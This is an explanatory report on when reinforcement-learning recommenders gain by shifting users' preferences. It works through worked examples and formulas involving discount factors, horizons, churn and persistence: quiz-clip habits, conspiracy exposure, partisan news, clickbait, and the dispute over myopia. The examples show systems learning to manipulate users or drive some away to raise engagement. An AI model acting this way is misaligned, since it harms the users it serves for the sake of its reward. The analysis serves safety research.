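# How the discount factor and retraining schedule affect a recommender's incentive to manipulate its users

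## How a recommender can gain by changing its users

A recommender system is software that picks a few items, such as videos, songs or news stories, to show a person from a catalogue too large to browse. The companies that run these systems can rarely measure directly whether they serve a user well, so they train them to raise engagement, which is behaviour they can log, such as clicks, watch time and return visits. A system does this mostly by learning what the user likes and showing more of it. But the items it shows also affect what the user likes, so it can raise engagement by changing the user's preferences.

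Suppose a video app has a user who enjoys long woodworking films. Few people make good ones, so the app soon runs short, and the user clicks on about three in ten of those it can still offer. The app also has an endless supply of short quiz clips, and the user clicks on two in ten of these. Now suppose the app shows only quiz clips, and after twenty of them the user has picked up the habit, so the click rate rises to four in ten and stays there. The app gets about two fewer clicks from those twenty clips than it would have from woodworking films. After that it gains one extra click for every ten items, so it recovers the loss after another twenty and is ahead from then on. Training that counts clicks over several hundred items would favour this plan, but training that counts only the next click never would.

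These numbers are only an illustration, but researchers have proposed several reasons why some tastes might be worth more to a recommender than others. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest that more content may exist for some tastes and that strong tastes may produce more engagement than weak ones. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who set out the worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, stressed predictability instead. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that click-maximizing algorithms will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable".

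Russell presented this as already happening, with political extremism among its results. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes the passage from his book and accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave this way, but doubts that present systems do. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, and that the gain would probably be too small to detect amid noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. It adds that getting someone to watch more by introducing them to a new channel is different from changing what they want. These objections are fair, since Russell's passage describes a mechanism without measuring it. Whether the mechanism has any effect depends on what training counts as reward and over how long a period, so it helps to describe it more exactly.

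### Recommendation as a decision process

Researchers who want a recommender to plan ahead usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. This is the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2019), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe a production system at YouTube in these terms:

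- The state *s* describes the user at a given moment. At YouTube it is a list of numbers that a neural network updates from the user's history.
- The action *a* is the recommendation, out of millions of videos.
- The reward *r* is a number computed from the response, such as a click or the time watched.
- The transition function *T* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
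- The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later reward counts.

The system learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible recommendation in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

The recommender's state does not include the user's tastes. It is built from behaviour, and different tastes can produce the same behaviour. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023; first circulated in 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who receive the same three articles about student politics and click on all of them. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's state may well be identical for the two of them, yet Alice is more likely to open the next article, which is on federal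 politics. The difference comes from something outside the recorded state, which we can call the preference state. It consists of the user's current tastes, beliefs and habits, and it determines how the user responds to each item.

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's causal diagram, one arrow runs from the preference state to the next recorded state, because taste affects clicks. Another runs from each recommendation to the next preference state, because what people read and watch may change their interests. Together, these arrows form a path from recommendation to preference state to later clicks to reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a recommender's policy exploits this path to increase long-term engagement. The recommender has an incentive to use the path only if doing so raises the expected reward. In the quiz-clip case, the path exists from the first clip, but using it raises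 the expected reward only if training counts reward more than forty items ahead.

Carroll and colleagues (2022) express this as a product *u·x*, where the vector *u* represents the user's preferences, the vector *x* represents an item, and the product is the value the user gets from engaging with that item. A recommender can raise the product by choosing an *x* that fits *u*, or by moving *u* towards the items it can recommend. Ordinary engagement metrics assign no value, positive or negative, to the change in *u* itself.

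User tampering changes the environment the system acts in, whereas reward tampering interferes with the function that scores the system. The user who has come to like quiz clips does click on them, and the app counts the clicks correctly. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this difference rules out several remedies from the reward-tampering literature, because those remedies assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on the states the system observes. But a recommender can't learn unless its state reflects how users respond.

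### The discount factor and the length of a step

With discounting, the total that training maximizes is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward from the current recommendation, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ = 0 only the first term survives and the system is myopic: its training counts the immediate reward and nothing else. In the quiz-clip example the gain begins twenty items in. At γ = 0.9 the first click of that gain counts for 12% of its face value, and at γ = 0.99 for 82%.

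The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so a discounted system puts the same total weight on reward as one that counts 1/(1−γ) steps in full and ignores the rest. This number is the effective horizon for discounting alone, and it is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) gives it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent optimizes. But at γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still has a weight of 0.37, and everything beyond it makes up 37% of the total weight, so a large gain further out can still change what the system chooses.

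How far ahead a system plans depends on both γ and the length of a step, which is not fixed. Tallec and colleagues point out that the horizon in real time is the number of steps multiplied by the duration of each, so an agent that keeps the same γ while its steps get shorter becomes more short-sighted. A factor of 0.99 per day gives an effective horizon of about 100 days, while 0.99 per recommendation gives one of about 100 items, which a person flicking through short videos may get through in one sitting. For a user who sees 50 items a day, the per-item factor that matches 0.99 per day is about 0.9998, an effective horizon of about 5,000 items.

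Published recommenders use very different discount factors. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) train a music recommender with γ = 0.9 per track within a listening session, which gives an effective horizon of about ten tracks, or perhaps half an hour of music. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) mention an earlier news recommender with γ = 0.4 per recommendation, a horizon that barely extends past the next item.

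Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) instead discount by session on the short-video platform Kuaishou. Their paper, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, applies γ = 0.95 once per session and no discount between requests within a session, which gives an effective horizon of about 20 visits to the app. They chose this because discounting at every request would leave future sessions with almost no weight. For example, if a session contained 20 requests, a reward five sessions away would keep 77% of its value under their scheme, but only about 0.6% if the same 0.95 applied at each request.

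Engineers seem to choose γ for reasons that have little to do with influence on users. Chen and colleagues use it to reduce the variance of their gradient estimates, which makes training less noisy. Cai and colleagues chose 0.95 because it did better than other values in their live system. So routine tuning may set a value that helps determine whether a recommender gains by changing its users.

Maystre and colleagues say that large recommenders almost invariably optimize short-term metrics, and Matveev and colleagues say much the same of retrieval models, which produce the first list of candidates. But the podcast recommender that Maystre and colleagues built at Spotify, which serves hundreds of millions of people, optimizes for listening habits that take months to form. Pinterest also uses rewards for long-term engagement and retention in several parts of its service, according to *Long-term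 User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026).

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

A recommender with a long horizon is not necessarily changing its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced terms for distinguishing whether an incentive exists, whether a learner would come to respond to it, and whether the learner does respond. The terms don't imply that the software wants anything. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would acquire the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

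A recommender could improve its score by driving away users who are hard to predict, so this incentive exists whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic algorithm can keep the incentive hidden, because its training doesn't account for how today's recommendations affect who uses the system tomorrow. An outer loop, a slower process that selects among learning systems by their measured results, can reveal it again. Even then, the system may not act on the incentive, because it may be too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away, or because the system may improve its score more easily in other ways, such as by making more accurate predictions.

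The distinction matters because it affects whether a recommender that behaves well today will continue to do so. If the incentive is absent, making the model more capable changes nothing. If it is hidden, a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure may reveal it. If it is revealed but the model was too weak to act on it, more data or a larger network may make the model capable of doing so. Krueger and colleagues admit that these cases are difficult to tell apart by experiment, since a model can also fail to pursue an incentive because of too little training or chance.

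Kasirzadeh and Evans use two coarser terms. They call tampering "learnable" when the system can raise its expected reward by influencing the preference state. A system "exploits" tampering when, in at least one state, its learned policy recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences.

That imaginary comparison also helps to separate manipulation from drift, the change in users that nobody optimizes for. Suppose a feed keeps offering whatever the user clicked yesterday, and the user's tastes narrow as a result. If training counted only the next click, the system got no reward for changing later tastes, and its policy should be much the same in a world where tastes stayed fixed. The quiz-clip policy would not appear in that world, because there would be no reason to show the clips if the click rate stayed at two in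 ten. The users in the two cases may look alike from outside, so a measured change in tastes is weak evidence of an incentive.

Removing a recommender's incentive to change its users' preferences does not stop those preferences from drifting. Krueger and colleagues distinguish a system with no incentive to change preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first kind, because people also change their minds after hearing a good argument.

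Krueger and colleagues use a broader term, auto-induced distributional shift, for any change in the data a system receives that the system's own behaviour has caused. The term covers both drift and manipulation. If a crash predictor is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads, it faces a distributional shift, but its own behaviour did not cause that shift. A recommender can cause a shift in two ways. It can change the mix of users, as when inflammatory stories attract people with extreme views and put moderates off, or it can change a given user's interests. Only the second happens through a change in the preference state.

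### What counts as manipulation

There is no agreed definition of manipulation by software. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in existing accounts: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. This report uses a definition based on incentives. A recommender manipulates when its policy shifts the preference state because the shift brings more reward later. A manipulation incentive exists when such a policy earns more reward than any policy that does not deliberately shift the preference state. "Deliberately" means that the optimization has selected for the shift, and does not imply that the system is aware of it.

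This sense doesn't depend on whether the user noticed or was worse off, so it also covers cases that most people would welcome, such as Spotify's podcast recommender. Its designers found that the podcasts a person is most likely to try are often not the ones that person will stick with, and they steer recommendations towards shows that may become a habit. An early recommendation changes the listener, who then produces engagement for months. This is the same causal structure as in the quiz-clip case.

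*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same mathematical example can describe influence that seems illegitimate or influence that seems desirable, depending on the story told around it. People may use tutoring or therapy software, for instance, mainly because they want it to influence them. Because people change anyway, the paper measures influence against a baseline, which is how the user would have developed had the system done nothing. Even with that baseline, an operator can calculate when training will favour a shift in the user, but neither that calculation nor engagement data can show whether the user would have agreed to it.

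## The horizon at which manipulation repays its cost

A recommender has an incentive to manipulate a user if some plan that first shifts the user's preference state has a higher discounted total reward than the best plan that leaves that state alone. Each plan's total is the sum of its expected reward at each step multiplied by that step's discount weight.

In the simplest case, the shifting plan earns *c* less per step than the alternative for the first *k* steps, then *g* more per step for the rest of the interaction. In the quiz-clip example, *k* is 20 and both *c* and *g* are 0.1 clicks per item, because the user clicks on three in ten woodworking films, but on two in ten quiz clips at first and four in ten later.

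### Deriving the condition

Suppose training counts *H* steps in full, with no discounting. The shifting plan loses *ck* during the setup and gains *g* in each of the remaining *H* − *k* steps. It comes out ahead when g(H − k) > ck, which rearranges to

H > k(1 + c/g).

The right-hand side is the break-even point, and the shortest horizon beyond it is the break-even horizon. For the quiz clips, the break-even point is 20 × 2 = 40 items. If the later gain were half as large, at 0.05 clicks per item, the break-even point would be 60 items. It can't fall below *k*, however large the gain, because a horizon that ends before the shift is complete includes none of the gain. In their 2024 paper on influenceable preferences, Carroll and colleagues call the reward lost during the setup an "opportunity cost".

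Now suppose training discounts but never ends. A fraction γ^k of the total weight then falls after the setup. So the plan pays when gγ^k > c(1 − γ^k), or

γ^k > c/(c + g).

For the quiz clips this means γ^20 > 1/2, so γ must exceed about 0.966, which gives an effective horizon of 29 items. This is well short of the break-even horizon of 40 because a discounted sum has a long tail. At γ = 0.966, half the weight still lies beyond the twentieth item. Setting the effective horizon below the break-even horizon therefore may not remove the incentive. The discrepancy grows with the size of the gain. If *g* were nine times *c*, an effective horizon of about nine items would be enough to make a twenty-item setup worthwhile. The two measures agree exactly only when the setup takes a single step, because γ > c/(c + g) is then the same condition as 1/(1−γ) > 1 + c/g.

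With both a discount factor and a last step, the gaining steps carry a weight proportional to γ^k − γ^H, and the condition becomes

γ^k(c + g) > c + gγ^H.

As *H* grows, the last term approaches zero and the condition reduces to the previous one. As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes H > k(1 + c/g). If the app counts reward over 60 items, the threshold for the quiz clips rises from 0.966 to 0.976. If it counts 40 or fewer, no discount factor makes the plan worthwhile.

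Here *H* is the number of steps remaining. In a fixed-length episode, a plan that starts halfway through has only the second half to make up for the reward it gives up at first. Carroll and colleagues contrast this with a system that replans at every step, always the same number of steps ahead. Such a system never nears the end of its planning horizon, so it has as much incentive to start shifting a user's preferences late as early.

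### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a user called Bob, whom a system can either leave alone or expose to conspiracy theories. At first Bob values being left alone at 10 and being exposed at −100. After one exposure he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values being exposed again at 100 and being left alone at −100.

A system that never influences Bob earns 10 per step. By comparison, the first exposure earns 110 less and each later one earns 90 more, so the break-even point is 1 + 110/90, or about 2.2 steps. Over two steps, influencing him earns −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, so influence earns more when the horizon H is at least 3. With discounting and an infinite horizon, influence earns more when γ is above 110/200 = 0.55. If their steps were comparable to Bob's, the music recommender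 with γ = 0.9 would be above this threshold and would influence him, while the early news recommender with γ = 0.4 would be below it and leave him alone.

The threshold is this low because of the numbers the authors chose. One could also object that Bob's initial aversion ought to grow with the horizon, since he would hate a lifetime as a conspiracy theorist far more than an afternoon. Then *c* would rise along with *H*, and the plan might never yield a net gain. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could inflate his own ratings just as well, and that this escalation has no natural end. The question doesn't arise for a recommender trained on clicks, because it counts each click as one click whether Bob makes it before or after his conversion.

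A second example in the same paper has an even lower threshold. The user at first rates being left alone at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, rates them at 25 and 20. Compared with never influencing the user, influence earns the system 5 less at the first step and 15 more at each later step. With *c* = 5 and *g* = 15, influence therefore gives a higher discounted return at any γ above 0.25, even though the user would rather be left alone in both states. The break-even condition depends on how high the ratings are in each state, and this can outweigh what the user prefers in either of them.

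### A political news reader

The simulation in Kasirzadeh and Evans allows the same calculation with click rates. One simulated reader clicks on 40% of articles from their own political side and 10% of articles from the other. Research on social media has found that exposure to opposing views can make people more partisan. The simulation models this effect crudely: each opposing article multiplies the reader's click rate on own-side articles by a random factor. The first version of the paper draws that factor uniformly from 1.01 to 1.10, for an average of 1.055.

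Showing one opposing article loses the recommender 0.3 clicks. On average, it raises the click rate on own-side articles from 0.4 to 0.422, a gain of 0.022 clicks on each one shown later. The recommender needs to show 14 own-side articles to make up the loss. If there is no fixed end, it needs a discount factor γ above about 0.93. With the largest increase in the range, it would need 8 articles, or a γ above about 0.88, and with the smallest it would need 75 articles.

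Training uses γ = 0.999 and episodes of 30 recommendations. Discounting alone would give an effective horizon of 1,000 steps, and the thirtieth click still counts 97% as much as the first, so the episode length sets the practical horizon. Lowering γ to 0.95 would have left the recommender with an incentive to show an opposing article early, but cutting the episode to 14 articles would have removed that incentive at any γ.

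The factors multiply, so a second opposing article acts on a click rate that the first has already raised. With the average factor, the best plan of this kind shows 11 opposing articles and then 19 from the reader's own side. It yields about 14.8 clicks, compared with 12 from showing only own-side articles. A twelfth opposing article would not be worth it, mainly because the simulation caps click rates at 0.75. The calculation assumes the recommender starts with the reader's politics as an input, whereas a real learner would have to use some of its 30 recommendations to infer them.

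### Shifts that fade

So far the shift has been permanent. Let persistence, ρ, be the fraction of an induced shift that survives from one step to the next, and consider a setup of one step. The gain is *g* at the next step, *g*ρ at the one after, *g*ρ² after that, and so on. With discounting these add up to γg/(1 − γρ), which exceeds the cost *c* when

γ > c/(g + cρ).

At ρ = 1, this is the earlier threshold. At ρ = 0, it becomes γ > c/g, because the gain from the next step alone must exceed the cost. Even a recommender that valued the future as much as the present would gain only g/(1 − ρ) in total, so if g ≤ c(1 − ρ), no discount factor below 1 is enough.

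Fading matters a lot in the news reader example because the gain per article is so small. If 95% of the effect survived from each article to the next, the threshold for γ would rise from 0.93 to about 0.98. If less than about 93% survived, a single opposing article would never make up for its initial loss. The simulation assumes no fading, and this assumption affects the result at least as much as the choice of γ. For the quiz clips, recovering the two clicks lost during setup would require more than 95% of the habit to survive from each item to the next, so that at least half remained after 13 items.

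But persistence also depends on what the user sees in the meantime. Someone who develops a taste for quiz clips will probably keep it if they go on watching them. Bob is an extreme case, because he returns to his natural state as soon as the system leaves him alone. Influencing him still benefits the system, since each exposure that earns the reward also renews the shift. The relevant ρ is therefore the persistence under the recommendations the system would go on to make. We can learn little about it from evidence that people's tastes recover after they quit an app.

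*Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Brown and Agarwal, 2024) studies a related formal problem. In its model, a user's choices depend on their past choices, and a discount factor makes older choices count for less. For preferences in which an item's appeal stays between two linear functions of its weight in the user's memory, the paper gives an algorithm that performs, in the long run, about as well as if it could pick nearly any mix of choices for the user. This holds even when the user's memory is short, as long as the algorithm's objective does not change too often. A short memory therefore need not prevent a system from steering a user, though the system may have to keep doing so.

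### Users who leave

A recommender earns nothing from a user who has left. If each user stays from one step to the next with probability *s*, the expected value of a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by s^t as well as by the discount γ^t, so γ*s* replaces γ in every formula above.

This follows from a standard result that Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. An undiscounted sum of rewards that stops with the same probability at each step has the same expected value as a discounted sum that never stops. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, accordingly interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues. For the quiz clips, γ*s* has to exceed 0.966. If 4% of users left for good after every item, no discount factor would be high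 enough to make the plan worthwhile.

The substitution works only if both plans lose users at the same rate. Dewanto and Gallagher caution that a constant γ may be inaccurate when the chance of ending depends on the state or the action, and manipulation can change both. If *s* differs between the plans, the reward per step from ordinary engagement, *b*, no longer cancels out of the comparison. Let *s₀* be the usual probability of staying and *s₁* the probability after the shift. An unshifted user is worth b/(1 − γs₀) and a shifted one (b + g)/(1 − γs₁), so a shift that makes users more likely to stay can be worthwhile even when *g* is zero.

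Without discounting, a user who clicks on three items in ten and has a 2% chance of leaving after each item is worth 0.3/0.02 = 15 clicks. If a change in habits cut the chance of leaving to 1% and left the click rate the same, the user would be worth 30 clicks. The recommender could show 34 items in a row that the user doesn't click on to bring about this change and still gain clicks overall, as long as the user was no more likely to leave during that time. Because *g* = 0 here, the formula H > k(1 + c/g) puts the break-even point at infinity and so misses this incentive.

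The risk that users leave can also make manipulation less worthwhile. With a constant 2% chance of leaving, the quiz-clip plan is worth 16.7 clicks, against 15 for the woodworking films. But people may well be more likely to close an app that shows them things they don't yet like. If the chance of leaving doubled to 4% during the twenty setup clips, the plan would be worth only 11.6 clicks, below the films' 15.

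*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the probability of continuing a function of the state and the action, which is the general form that such cases require. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback*, analyse an extreme version, where a user leaves at the first item they dislike. In their example, two types of user are equally common and the recommender cannot tell them apart. It can offer one category that both types like about 80% of the time, or another that the first type likes 95% of the time and the second type only 10%.

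The first category is more likely to get an immediate like (80% against 52.5%), but always showing it yields 4.01 expected likes per session, compared with 9.55 for always showing the second. Nearly all of those 9.55 likes come from the first type of user, who give 19 likes on average before leaving, while nine in ten of the second type leave at once. Users' tastes never change in this model, so this is not manipulation in the sense used here, but it shows that a recommender with a long horizon can gain likes by driving away half its users.

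### Why a long enough horizon is sufficient

The formulas above assume a constant cost and a constant gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a result, their Theorem 1, that needs neither. Its assumptions are:

- The problem has finitely many states and actions, and the user has two possible reward functions, an original one and an influenced one.
- Every action has a certain, known outcome.
- The user's reward function changes only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular state, which it is able to reach.
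- Once the reward function has changed, nothing can change it back.

Suppose that, after the influence, some policy earns a long-run average reward more than ε above that of any policy that never influences the user, for some ε > 0. By the theorem, every policy that maximizes the sum of the user's momentary rewards then influences the user if the horizon is long enough.

The proof constructs a policy that goes to the right state, takes the influence action, and then follows the better policy forever. It may lose reward on the way there, but only over a fixed number of steps, so the loss doesn't affect the long-run average. From then on, it gains an average of more than ε per step over any rival that doesn't influence the user, which eventually more than makes up for the initial loss. The proof treats the rivals as a finite set, so a single horizon can be long enough for the policy to beat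 them all.

That last step has a small gap, because the number of policies that depend on the time remaining grows with the horizon. But in a finite problem without randomness, such a policy can beat the best long-run average only by a bounded total, so it also falls behind. The simple formula works the same way, since the loss *ck* is fixed and the gain g(H − k) grows with H.

A similar result holds for discounting. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every finite Markov decision process has a critical discount factor below 1. Any policy that is optimal for some γ above this threshold is also optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the highest possible long-run average reward, so under the theorem's conditions it must influence the user. Dewanto and Gallagher cite an older result that the range of γ divides into a finite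 number of intervals, each with its own optimal policy. Bob's problem has two intervals, which meet at γ = 0.55. A more complicated problem may have several, and raising γ into the next interval can also remove an influence, as happens with clickbait.

The theorem depends heavily on the shift being irreversible. If a shift fades and the system doesn't renew it, the total gain is limited and the long-run average stays the same, so the condition fails. Bob's case also falls outside the theorem, because his original views return when the system leaves him alone. Influence increases reward there only because the system keeps repeating it. The theorem also doesn't specify how long "sufficiently long" is, and for a small gain it could be longer than anyone uses the app. The theorem is best read as a reason to expect the incentive to appear at some point as horizons grow. Locating that point still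 requires estimates of how much reward the system gives up to cause the shift, how much it gains afterward, and how long the shift lasts.

### Uncertain, gradual and uneven shifts

Those estimates are harder to apply to real users, who don't all respond the same way. Suppose only half of the app's users come to like quiz clips after twenty of them, and the app can then identify these users and return everyone else to woodworking films. The average gain per item halves, so the break-even point moves from 40 items to 60 and the threshold for γ from 0.966 to 0.980. If the app can't identify them and keeps showing quiz clips to everyone, losses from the other half cancel the gains, and the app never recovers its initial loss. Better knowledge of individual users can therefore create an incentive to manipulate them even if the horizon stays the same.

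Some users may not be open to a given shift. In the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, opposing articles have no effect on a centrist reader, so *g* is zero for that reader and no horizon is long enough to make manipulation worthwhile. Because the incentive depends on both the user and the shift, an average over all users can hide it.

The assumption that the gain arrives all at once, after the setup, is probably wrong as well. If the click rate on quiz clips climbed steadily from two in ten to four in ten over the first twenty clips, the app would start getting more clicks than usual about halfway through the setup and would break even after 21 items instead of 40. A model with a sudden shift can overstate the horizon that manipulation needs by nearly a factor of two.

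Differences in how long people stay can have an even larger effect. Suppose half of the app's users have a 10% chance of leaving after each item and the other half have a 1% chance. Without discounting, showing quiz clips to everyone gains the app an average of 2.8 extra clicks per user, because it loses only about 0.8 clicks on each user who leaves quickly and gains about 6.4 on each of the others. A calculation using the average probability of staying would wrongly predict a loss, because that average is 0.945, below the 0.966 that the quiz-clip plan needs.

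Fedus and colleagues, building on earlier work by Sozou, explain that when the rate of leaving is uncertain or varies between users, the share of users still present falls by a smaller percentage at each step. If rates of leaving follow an exponential distribution with mean *m*, the share left at time *t* is 1/(1 + *mt*), which in the long run declines much more slowly than it would at a constant percentage per step. Users who were never likely to leave make up a growing proportion of those who remain, and a slow manipulation has the most time to produce a net gain from them.

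## When a longer horizon removes the incentive

The quiz-clip plan lowers engagement at first and raises it later, so a longer horizon makes the plan more attractive. A longer horizon makes some other influence less attractive, because the gain comes first and the loss later. For example, a misleading headline gets a click today and makes the reader less likely to click tomorrow. Unlike a myopic recommender, one that plans far enough ahead has a reason to avoid that headline.

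Such cases have led some researchers to recommend keeping systems myopic and others to recommend longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues (2024) try to reconcile the two recommendations by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes twenty clips to give a user the quiz habit, a system trained on ten-item episodes never carries out the whole plan in training, so it can't learn how much reward the plan would bring. This assumes each episode starts with a fresh user. In a live app the same person keeps coming back, and several short episodes may add up to a shift that no single one could cause.

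A longer horizon also gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to make up the loss, which explains the break-even horizon and Theorem 1. Finally, if influence eventually lowers engagement, a longer horizon includes that later loss in the total that training maximizes. This only helps when the harm lowers the reward. If a feed makes people anxious but they click as much as before, lengthening the horizon won't discourage it.

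### Clickbait

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the effect of later losses with a system that can serve news or clickbait to a reader who is either normal or disillusioned. The system gets more reward from showing a normal reader clickbait than news, but clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, which reduces later reward.

In an invented example, a normal reader clicks on five in ten news items and eight in ten clickbait items. One clickbait item permanently disillusions the reader, who then clicks on two in ten news items and one in ten clickbait items. If training counts only one item, clickbait gets 0.8 clicks on average and news gets 0.5. Over ten items, serving clickbait first and then news gets 0.8 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.6 clicks, while serving only news gets 5. The best plan is to serve nine news items and then one clickbait item, which gets 5.3 clicks.

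Carroll and colleagues find the same policy optimal in their version: news at every step until the last, then clickbait. A longer episode therefore postpones the clickbait without removing it. The system can collect the bonus only once, and if it does so on the final item, the loss of trust falls outside the episode. The reader will probably open the app again, but training doesn't attribute the lower click rate in the next episode to the earlier clickbait. This policy requires the system to have some signal that the episode is about to end.

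By contrast, a system that replans at every step always serves news as long as it looks at least two items ahead, because the current item is never the last one in its plan.

Discounting without a last step gives a threshold instead. Let *b* be the extra reward from clickbait now and *l* the loss at each later step. Clickbait pays when *b* exceeds *l*γ/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

γ < b/(b + l).

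This is the earlier condition for a one-step setup, γ > c/(c + g), with *c* and *g* swapped. In the example, *b* and *l* are both 0.3, so the threshold is 0.5. At these click rates, the early news recommender, with γ = 0.4, would serve clickbait, but a system with the music recommender's γ of 0.9 would not.

The threshold rises if the harm takes time to appear. If one piece of clickbait did not affect the click rate until the twentieth item after it, the system would need a γ above about 0.89 to avoid clickbait.

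### How the incentive changes with the horizon

For any one kind of influence and any one horizon, there are three possibilities. The system can't bring the influence about, or it can but earns less by doing so, or the influence is optimal. Carroll and colleagues use the term "optimality progression" for the order in which these occur as the horizon grows from one step to infinity. They list twelve progressions with four stages or fewer and expect few real cases to need more. The most useful ones are these:

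| As the horizon grows, influence is | Reward structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| suboptimal, then optimal | an immediate cost, then a lasting gain | Bob and the conspiracy theories, optimal from 3 steps |
| impossible, then suboptimal, then optimal | a costly setup of several steps, then a lasting gain | quiz clips, possible from 20 items and optimal from 41 |
| impossible, then optimal | a setup that costs nothing, then a lasting gain | a series that is popular from the start and slowly forms a habit |
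| optimal, then suboptimal | an immediate gain, then a larger loss | clickbait |
| impossible, then suboptimal, then optimal, then suboptimal | a costly setup, then a gain that wears out and becomes a loss | the numerical example below |
| impossible, then optimal, then suboptimal, then optimal | a quick gain after the setup, then a setback, then a smaller lasting gain | a craze that people tire of before some of it becomes routine |

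Carroll and colleagues work through the fifth pattern in numbers. At the start, the system commits either to influencing the user at every step or to never doing so. Leaving the user alone earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each time. The user can't change within a single step, so influence is possible only from a horizon of two. Over *H* steps, for *H* of at least 2, it earns

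−½H² + 11½H − 41,

compared with *H* for leaving the user alone. At five steps influence is still behind, by 4 to 5. At six it leads by 10 to 6. Its lead peaks at 14 points for horizons of ten and eleven steps, and at fifteen it is still ahead by 19 to 15. At sixteen it falls behind again, by 15 to 16, and it never recovers. Influence is therefore optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15.

Unlike the clickbait case, this example fits the definition of manipulation used so far, because the shift itself produces the later reward. A longer horizon can therefore remove a true incentive to manipulate. But this result depends on the system being unable to stop. If it could return the user to the original state after eleven steps without losing any reward, it would keep its 14-point lead, and therefore the incentive, at every longer horizon. A real recommender can change what it shows at any time,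 though it may not be able to undo its earlier effects on the user.

In this example, influence is optimal for fixed horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but no discount factor γ makes it optimal when there is no last step. It comes closest at a γ of about 0.8, where it falls 7 points short. Discounting shrinks the gains more than the early losses, and it never removes the later losses entirely. So influence is optimal with a fixed horizon of ten steps but not with γ = 0.9, which also has an effective horizon of ten steps.

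The incentive can also appear and disappear repeatedly as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case where influence yields a reward of 1 per step, while leaving the user alone yields almost nothing on the first step and then 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on. Influence is then optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They regard such cases as contrived.

A more practical difficulty is that the same app may offer several ways to influence users, each with its own thresholds. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait, which allows the recommender to learn how to make users addicted.

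In the earlier examples, taken separately, an app gains from clickbait when γ is below 0.5 and from the quiz-clip plan when γ is above 0.966. An app that could do either would therefore avoid both when γ is between those values. If the loss of trust took 20 items to appear, this safe range would shrink to between 0.89 and 0.966. If it took 100 items, there would be no safe range, and the app would gain from at least one of the two at any γ.

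### The dispute over myopia

The argument for myopic systems, as Krueger and colleagues put it, is that a myopic learner has no incentive to shift its users, because a shift can improve only future performance. Designers who rely on myopia don't need to predict which manipulations a system might find or decide which changes in taste are acceptable. But Krueger and colleagues warn that myopia is harder to achieve than it looks, since an outer loop can undo it.

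The argument assumes that any benefit from changing the user arrives after the reward for the current step. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) restate a theorem from Everitt and others (2021) that covers single-decision problems and doesn't make this assumption. Roughly, a system has an incentive to control a variable if being able to set that variable separately would change the best reward it could achieve. According to the theorem, such an incentive can arise if and only if a causal path runs from the action, through the variable, to the reward. A recommender can therefore have an incentive to change a user's preference within a single step, if the recommendation changes the preference and the preference affects the response that counts as reward. Whether it does have one depends on the probabilities and rewards in the particular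 case.

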